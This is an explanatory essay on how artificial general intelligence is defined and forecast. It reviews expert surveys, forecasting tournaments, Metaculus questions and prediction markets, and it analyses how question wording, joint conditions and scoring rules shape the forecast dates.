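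Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the last problem with an imaginary successor to o3 that always finds the right web page and can download and run any code it needs. It would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. It would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn a new skill from experience without further training. They expect it would fail badly at many real tasks.

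Their main argument is that new technologies transform economies slowly. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and governments had to adapt the law. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year. They also separate capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. A very capable AI can remain a tool if people keep supervising it. This is close to Karnofsky's position, and Gwern's reply about the appeal of agents applies here too.

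The historical argument is good evidence against sudden change, but it isn't decisive. Electricity needed new wiring and new factories, while a new model can reach existing computers within a day. A sufficiently capable AI might also do some of the reorganising, which no earlier technology could. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They propose studying whether trials could become faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. Their disagreement with people who expect rapid change is therefore partly about which delays AI can shorten.

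The 2026 essay also reports a test of open-ended research in which frontier AI agents wrote papers and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models to get early warning if AI begins to automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor called for such warnings in 2025, adding that definitions of AGI don't provide them, because a system could be an AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being an AGI.

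Watching for a specific capability in this way is an alternative to a general threshold, and some AI companies already watch for several. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracked whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up their own development. Anthropic's research threshold is another example. Crossing such a threshold can call for a particular precaution, such as better security, whereas it is unclear what anyone should do on learning that a model is an AGI. The thresholds also apply to narrow systems, since a program that could design a dangerous virus would be a serious problem even if it could do nothing else.

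A list of dangers includes only those somebody has thought of. Broad competence is a reason to expect abilities that nobody tested for, so general measures remain useful as a warning that the list may be out of date. Specific thresholds also have measurement problems, as the uncertainty over Anthropic's thresholds showed.

Until April 2026, the claim that nothing follows from a declaration of AGI had one clear exception, because a declaration would have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft. But that consequence came from their contract. Laws and contracts can make any threshold matter, and the less the threshold corresponds to a real change in what AI can do, the more the parties have to argue about the wording.

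### Disagreements about facts and about the word

If two sides have a complete record of what a system can do, at what cost and with how much help, and still disagree about whether it is human-level, they are disagreeing about what the term means. Story's dispute with Chen and colleagues over bodily skills is of this kind, and so is the dispute over whether an oracle could be generally intelligent. A complete record would not settle Vannacci's objection either, because no performance could answer it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", which implies that "yes in one sense and no in another" is a fair answer to Chen and colleagues' question as they asked it.

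Better evidence would settle, or at least narrow, other disagreements. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect models to fail when conditions differ from those of the test, and researchers can check this by changing the conditions. Nobody yet knows whether skill at checkable problems will carry over to open-ended research, but repeated trials like those Kapoor and colleagues plan should help show whether it does. Evidence can also show how long a capable system takes to change an economy, though getting the answer may take years.

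Majumdar's relativity result explains how a dispute can move from one group to the other. "Is it an AGI?" is partly a question about the word until someone fixes the tasks, their mix, the scoring and the budget. After that, it is a question of measurement. People can still argue about which tasks to choose, based on what they want to know. An employer deciding whether to hire, a government worried about weapons and a philosopher interested in minds have good reasons to choose differently, so one system could pass the employer's test and fail the philosopher's without anyone having made a mistake.

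## Dates from surveys of experts and superforecasters

Anyone who surveys experts about when human-level AI will arrive must first give them all the same definition, so that their dates refer to the same event. The surveyor can then name a probability and ask for the year ("When will the chance reach 50%?"), or name a year and ask for the probability. Finally, the surveyor has to combine hundreds of answers into a single date. All of these choices affect the result, and two similar definitions have produced dates more than a century apart.

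### From answers to a date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences when it will be feasible to build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells them to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them.

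In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve of probability against time. The researchers fitted a smooth rising curve (a cumulative gamma distribution) to each person's points and averaged the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

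That average may not describe anyone's opinion. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2047 and the other half gave it a 10% chance, the average would still be 50%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends showing the range that covers the middle half of respondents, so that readers can see how much opinions differ.

The form of the question also greatly affects the forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the researchers weight the two equally. Their published date of 2047 combines forecasts of about 2040 and about 2057.

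### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

In an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median of 2040–2050 for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) based their definition in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* on that one, but required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, which means that machines could meet the same standard in every occupation.

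| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The surveys also covered narrower abilities. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at translation by 2024, high-school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031, writing a best-seller by 2049 and surgery by 2053. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in under a year. Respondents gave most of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, including folding laundry, building a website that takes payments, and writing a song that listeners couldn't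 tell from a new one by Taylor Swift.

Respondents in 2023 expected a few tasks to take much longer. They estimated 17 years for wiring a new house, 22 years for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and 27 years (about 2050) for solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only 14 months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval, which probably contributed to the change. Researchers evidently changed their minds much less about the steps towards HLMI, since the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later.

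Small changes of opinion can also shift distant dates by many years. In the 2023 results, the average probability of full automation rises from 10% to 50% over 79 years, or about half a percentage point a year. If every respondent had added five points to each probability, the 50% date would have been roughly a decade earlier.

### Why "tasks" and "occupations" gave dates 69 years apart

In all three surveys, the 50% date for full automation of labour was more than 60 years later than the one for HLMI. The two should become feasible at about the same time, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people would seem to leave no job that people do better. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different groups, so no one had to give both dates. The gap must come mostly from the wording or from the surrounding questions.

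Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

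The respondents' examples count against the physical-work explanation. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). If they had expected robotics to cause the delay, they would presumably have named manual trades more often. They may also have overrated the difficulty of their own profession, since they were all AI researchers.

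The 2016 data give some support to the idea that thinking about particular jobs pushes dates back. Researchers who had been undergraduates in North America expected HLMI in 74 years, but expected machines to take over the job of AI researcher in 124. They put a single occupation 50 years later than "every task", so the word "all" in "all occupations" can't fully explain the gap. People seem to think of more obstacles when they picture a real job. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave 109 years for the AI researcher's job and 104 for all jobs, which is impossible because all jobs include that one. These groups were small, as only 97 people answered the labour question in 2016, but the answers suggest that respondents had no settled view about dates so far away.

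The AI Impacts reanalysis recommends combining the two questions into one forecast. This is reasonable if both questions describe the same event, and it is better than quoting 2047 and ignoring 2116. But if many respondents were thinking about adoption when they answered the labour question, the combined date would be an average of dates for two different events.

A more common objection is that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns. Only 15% of those contacted took part in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that the project paid respondents and compared them with people who had not replied. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to take part, and those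 who did expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for their lower response rate would therefore make the overall date slightly earlier, a small change compared with the 17-year gap between the two question forms or the 69-year gap between the two definitions.

AI Impacts has since released results from a 2024 round under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The respondents answered about two years before the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, so even these results are weak evidence of what researchers expect now.

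### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Survey respondents have little incentive to be accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to provide one with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts over four months. Superforecasters are people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants worked in teams and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. Because the long-range questions could not be scored until 2100, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other good forecasters' answers.

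One question relied on a judge instead of a definition of AGI. It asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2016 survey paper, would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median answers.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
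| All experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A named judge makes the question fairly easy to settle, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgement as well as progress in AI. If they thought he would be quick to recognise AGI, they should have given higher probabilities than they would have using their own standards for AGI. The expert samples were also tiny, and most of the experts specialised in other risks, such as nuclear war.

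Another question asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, and used four tests instead of a judge to decide whether it had. A single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. These dates are for passing the tests, which a system could do without being able to do most jobs.

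The institute also sent participants a survey after the tournament, this time without incentives. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave this a median probability of 13% by 2070. Those who had also answered the Bostrom question during the tournament had given about 21% by 2050. A stricter definition could explain the drop, but not an inconsistency within the follow-up survey. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by 2072). Among experts, the figures were about 36% and 61%. Many people were evidently more willing to agree that AGI would arise than to give it a matching probability.

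### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute later replaced the single judge with a panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the project in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP). LEAP collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, and asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

In the first wave, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and outdo any human software engineer. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for "rapid". The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although a predicted share of votes is not the same as a probability.

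The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two can be. To adapt the example slightly, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it anyway if not. The average share the expert should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

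Because the institute scored answers by their squared error, 36% would also be the best answer to give. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The share and the probability are equal only if every panellist would recognise rapid progress when it happens and never see it when it doesn't.

Probably few respondents did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and the original report would have described those answers correctly by accident. Since nobody knows how many did so, the 23% is hard to interpret.

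titotal credits Yarrow Bouchard with first noticing the mistake. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also criticises the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. A respondent who expected AI to stagnate had no lower option, and making "slow" so ambitious may have encouraged everyone to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That answers the complaint about the missing option but not the concern that the descriptions influenced people.

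In December 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the question by saying that votes can be counted and used to score forecasters, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress has been. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to ask only about it. titotal suggested also asking for each person's own probability of rapid progress, which the institute couldn't score but most readers want to know.

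### What LEAP's Wave 8 dates mean

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The definition, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers all five parts of an operational criterion:

- **Tasks:** at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
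- **Comparison group:** professionals at the 90th percentile of their occupation, as they performed in 2025.
- **Threshold:** the AI has to outperform them.
- **Conditions:** the system is commercially available and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.
- **Judge:** more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that AGI exists.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree on this before 2100. The institute also asked when it would happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts' quartiles were 2039 and 2065.

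These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 puts it back in.

| By | Experts, assuming agreement before 2100 | Experts, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, which is the better date to compare with most other median forecasts. The date is approximate because it combines medians from two questions, and the median expert may be different for each.

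The requirement for agreement adds more uncertainty. The institute did ask for a probability this time, which avoids the earlier mix-up, but it asked for the probability of a majority vote. A system might meet the definition years before most of the panel accepted that it had. To check, the panelists would need something like OpenAI's GDPval comparisons for every office occupation, not only the 44 that GDPval covers. LEAP is also planned to last only three years, so a vote in 2050 would need a new panel.

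The institute's own article is also inconsistent about what counts as AGI. A footnote defines it as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile. Wording strongly affected the answers in the AI Impacts surveys, so the same people might well have given later dates for the footnote's definition.

LEAP's overall date of about 2057 is ten years later than the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. This is surprising because LEAP's definition is easier to meet than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. The LEAP panelists had also seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. However, they include economists and policy experts, who may be more sceptical than AI researchers, and the word "every" in LEAP's definition, which refers to "every"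 occupation, may have prompted people to think of difficult jobs. The need for a majority to agree could also add years. The published results don't show how much each of these matters.

### The time-horizon forecasts in the same wave

Wave 8 also included forecasts that can be checked much sooner. The institute asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured on software tasks by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

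On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and about 20 minutes short of the experts'. The experts had expected growth to continue at its average pace from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months, which meant going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December. Mythos Preview was well above that trend.

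Their longer-range answers were more conservative. The median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the April record, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. Experts therefore seem to have expected the trend to hold for the rest of 2026 and then slow down, although the evidence at the time suggested, if anything, faster growth.

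Anyone who expected longer horizons to bring AGI closer should probably have switched to an earlier AGI date after 8 May. LEAP has since asked its panel about other topics. In Wave 10, for example, the panel forecast health, economic growth and life satisfaction under different speeds of AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

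LEAP's repeated questions are a better guide to how opinion is changing, because the same people answer each time. In Wave 8, LEAP repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are modest changes after nine months of rapid progress.

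### Differences between groups

Experts on the same panel can disagree widely even about a narrow and well-defined event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 LEAP question on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The median alone would not show this disagreement.

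People who volunteer for a forecasting exercise may also differ from those researchers select. The AI Futures Project runs an online survey that anyone can take. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the 2025 round gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Like LEAP's definition, this one leaves out physical work. It is stricter because it requires every task, yet the date is some 17 to 20 years earlier than LEAP's conditional medians. People who seek out a survey by a group known for forecasting rapid progress probably expect rapid progress themselves.

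Employees of AI companies also expect more from AI than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Some of the second gap may reflect real differences in the work, because much of Anthropic's work is programming and AI is better at that than at most jobs. The staff also see new models before the public does. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the survey can't show how much of the staff's optimism predates their jobs there.

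## Dates from public forecasting questions

Anyone can enter a forecast on a public forecasting site and change it at any time, whereas LEAP chooses its experts and decides when to ask them about AGI. Metaculus, one such site, combines its users' forecasts into a median and scores the users for accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the scoring motivates people to revisit their forecasts as news comes in. But users don't get a score until a question is resolved, so the incentive is weaker for questions about AGI than for questions about next month's election.

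Two Metaculus questions from 2020 are the clearest attempt to forecast separate dates for a weaker and a stronger stage of AI. Each has nearly two thousand forecasters and requires a single system to meet four conditions.

### The conditions for "weakly general AI"

The weaker question comes from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early wording, with four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete:

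1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which meant fooling half the judges in text.
2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas or a comparable set of problems.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

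A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" refers to the piano. If "wide" is changed to "narrow", "it" refers to the door. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to know something about pianos and doors to tell which one "it" refers to.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for learning programs because points are rare. The player has to climb down ladders, get past a skull and fetch a key before scoring, so a program that presses buttons at random almost never earns a point to learn from. Specialised programs have explored the game thoroughly, but typically with far more than 100 hours of practice.

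The system must also be "unified", meaning, for example, that it can explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This excludes a bundle of specialised programs, so it would probably exclude Drexler's collection of services. The wording is less clear about whether a chatbot would qualify if it wrote and trained a separate program to play the game, which current software agents might well try.

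### The conditions for "general AI"

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a higher standard, with tasks that "at least some humans" can complete. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives these conditions:

1. Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
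2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system may use suitable robot hardware.
3. Average at least 90% on a question-and-answer test by Hendrycks and colleagues that covers dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only one program per problem.

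The "unified" rule applies here too. The system should be able to name the parts of the car as it assembles them.

Metaculus has made the wording of both questions more lenient. The weaker one originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but Metaculus has since dropped that limit, which no outsider could have checked. By March 2026 it had also removed the 75% minimum in each subject from the knowledge test, leaving only the average. A system could now fail badly in one subject and still pass, so old and new dates for general AI refer to slightly different events.

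### Which conditions AI has met

AI has met most of the written conditions, at least in substance. The others require someone to set up a game, a robot or a long session with judges.

| Question | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Loebner-type Turing test | Met in substance, but the contest ended in 2019 |
| Weak | Winograd schemas | Met |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | Met |
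| Weak | Montezuma's Revenge | No published run by a unified system seems to qualify |
| General | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Apparently never tried with images and audio |
| General | Model car | Apparently never tried |
| General | Broad knowledge test | Met, on the current wording |
| General | APPS programming problems | Probably within reach, but developers now report harder tests |

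Whether the condition in the first row has been met is debatable. Language models have passed Jones and Bergen's tests, but the judges in those tests were not experts, unlike the Loebner judges. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted it as met in a February 2026 post reported by Blockchain News, along with every other weak condition except the Atari game.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* also treats Montezuma's Revenge as the reason the weak question is still open. It describes an informal trial of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer through its screen, and reports that Operator had trouble with spatial relationships in other games. Newer models are much better at unfamiliar games, as their ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but those games wait for the player, while the hazards in Montezuma's Revenge keep moving. The rule limits the amount of play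 rather than the elapsed time, so an experimenter could pause the game while the model thinks.

The two-hour Turing test is much harder than any test in Jones and Bergen's experiments. A judge could ask for a tasteless joke that most people would tell but a commercial model would refuse to write. A voice message could also expose the machine, since speech was still harder to fake than text in early 2026. But one well-designed demonstration is enough, so a machine that usually fails might pass by luck.

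### How the dates have moved

In early 2020, the median forecast for weakly general AI was around 2050. The Decoder later reported a median of January 2026, and Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* quotes a median of 18 October 2025. The question was still open after that date. The table gives later medians, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets where Metaculus showed them.

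| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2026 (2025–2029) | April 2030 (October 2026–April 2038) |
| 30 June 2025 | February 2027 (November 2025–December 2029) | – |
| 5 September 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026–May 2030) | – |
| 13 October 2025 | August 2027 (March 2026–March 2031) | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028–June 2045) |
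| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026–March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029–June 2041) |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026–November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028–October 2036) |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The latest Metaculus median for general AI is 15 April 2030, only eleven days later than the median in February 2025. Nearly 22 months have passed since then, so the forecast wait has fallen from five years to less than three and a half.

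The two dates also fit badly with the answers to a third question, which asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear. In the second half of 2026, the median on Metaculus was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. The same calculation in October 2025 put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the third question. Still, the order makes sense if forecasters think a machine could outthink everyone before anybody has it build the model car that the general AI question requires.

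### Why the weaker date slipped

Between early 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved about two years later, even though AI improved a great deal. A simple explanation is that nobody runs the required tests, since a company gains little from a good score on a 1984 video game.

A narrower question gives this some support. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes by 29 April 2026. That was about 18 months before the median for the whole weak question, even though the 30-minute limit is far stricter than the weak question's 100 hours. The extra 18 months would then reflect the "unified" rule and the time needed for someone to prove that one system can do everything. However, the narrower question had only 62 forecasters, who may have been more optimistic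 than the other group.

If the missing event is a test that people might not bother to run, the forecast date will move later even when forecasters learn nothing new. Suppose the chance that somebody settles the question is about 29% every year. The chance that it stays open for two years is then 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, so the median is two years away. If the question is still open a year later, the median is again two years away, so the forecast date has moved one year later.

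The actual dates moved somewhat faster than that. On 30 June 2025, the weak median on Metaculus was 19 months away. By 20 June 2026, it was 24 months away. The date had slipped by about sixteen and a half months in just under twelve. The passage of time could account for most of that, but forecasters must also have become a little more pessimistic.

The rules give reason to doubt that missing tests are the whole explanation, because they don't require a formal test. A developer's confident and credible statement that its system can meet the conditions is enough, and a panel of the question's author and two AI experts can rule on a dispute. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes later. A late test of an existing model might therefore produce an early date, depending on how much its developer had described at release.

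Second, the forecast date for general AI moved from April 2030 to October 2033 in less than eight months of 2025. Waiting for a test can push the date back by only about one month for each month that passes, so forecasters must have changed their minds about something else, such as the pace of AI progress or the difficulty of the conditions.

Third, both dates became earlier after June 2026, the weak date by more than nine months, although no one had announced a successful joint test. New models or bolder company statements could have caused this, because either would make a qualifying announcement seem closer.

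If the 2025 delays reflected doubts about progress, those doubts were mostly mistaken. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that AI beat most forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. He writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his own forecasts often assumed a pace halfway between the old and new trends. Metaculus users may have been cautious for the same reason.

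The "key factors" that Metaculus users post and vote on are little help. In March 2026 the list showed AI companies losing their funding as bringing general AI earlier, and reliable long-running agents as bringing it later. Perhaps voters misread the labels or were joking. The December list includes the AI Futures Project's timelines update of 10 November, which may have moved some forecasters.

### The arithmetic of joint conditions

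Requiring one system to do four things makes an event much less likely than any one of the four. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met by some year, and the conditions are independent, the chance of all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

Someone who thinks AI will probably meet each condition by 2030 can therefore give a date after 2030 for meeting all of them without contradiction. Each condition would need a chance of about 84% for the joint chance to reach 50%. In a year when each has a 50% chance, the joint chance is about 6%.

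Real conditions are not independent, because a better model tends to do better at everything. If the four always succeeded or failed together, the joint chance would be 80%. The general question falls between these two cases, because conversation, knowledge and programming depend largely on the same model, while the car also needs capable robot hands. If the first three are treated as one event with an 80% chance, and the car as an independent event with the same chance, the joint chance is 64%.

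Proof acts as a fifth condition. If there is an even chance that a developer demonstrates or vouches for a qualifying system by then, 64% becomes 32%. This matters most for the weak question, where three of the four conditions are practically certain. A forecaster could be 90% sure that a current system would pass the Atari test but see a 50% chance of anyone showing it by 2028, which gives 45% for the whole question. Forecasters whose median is 2028 may therefore think AI will have the ability sooner.

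The forecasts give a rough idea of which requirements for general AI cause the delay. In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's separate question about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet gave a machine an 85% chance of passing that two-hour Turing test before 2030. For general AI, the quartile and median from the same month imply a chance of about 31% by the start of 2030. If both groups of forecasters held the same views, the remaining requirements would have only about a 37% chance of being met by then, even if a machine passed the Turing test (0.31 ÷ 0.85). Much of the doubt was probably about the car, since the knowledge test was already within reach and programming was improving quickly. Some of it may have been about images and audio, which the bet does not include.

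### Markets that settle by announcement or judgement

Other forecasting questions have no list of tests. On Kalshi, an American exchange, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is roughly the probability they give the event. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists a contract that pays out if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. The announcement must be explicit, and phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" do not count.

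In June 2026 the prices implied a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029 and 73% before 2031. That month, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI by March 2029. The traders and the forecasters are different people, but the gap is so large that many of them probably expect a company to announce AGI well before any system meets Barnett's conditions.

An announcement is easy to verify, so Metaculus had no trouble settling a question on whether OpenAI would claim GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release (it did not). But a forecast of an announcement is a forecast of a company's behaviour. A company might announce AGI early to attract investors, or avoid the word because regulators are watching. The contract rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* name OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome, so the company would be judging its own achievement. In April,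 the contract's prices implied a 44% chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI before 2030.

In September, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the beginning of the "AGI era", International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported. Under the wording of Kalshi's any-company contract, the phrase alone should not count, because it does not explicitly say that OpenAI has achieved AGI. A trader could still argue that OpenAI had announced an AGI, since an AGI era would seem to need one. Millions of dollars could depend on how the contract is read, but the result would not show what Astra can do.

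Traders on Manifold use play money, and the person who creates a market usually decides the outcome. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* defines AGI as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can, with no tests or scores. This is closer to what most people mean by AGI than a model-car test is, but two honest judges could disagree about almost any system. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 depended on agreement among "industry experts". One trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. Another bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" rule, which meant they were still forecasting the Metaculus conditions instead of the experts' opinion.

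The sites' headline figures can differ even when their criteria are the same. Manifold's copy of the general question showed an "expected" year of 2036, which is an average, while Metaculus reports a median. A small chance that AGI takes until late in the century makes the average later but hardly affects the median. The Information reported that traders on another Manifold market, which defined AGI differently, saw about a 50% chance of AGI before 2036, which implies a median of about 2036.

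As long as nobody edits them, fixed conditions let anyone check the outcome and compare forecasts made years apart, but they can become outdated. The conditions set in 2020 served as a proxy for general ability because no machine could meet them, but developers have since met several with systems whose generality is still disputed. A judge can consider what people have learned since the question opened, such as how little an exam score reveals about memory. Forecasters then have to predict how the judge will decide, as they did with Nick Bostrom in the 2022 tournament.

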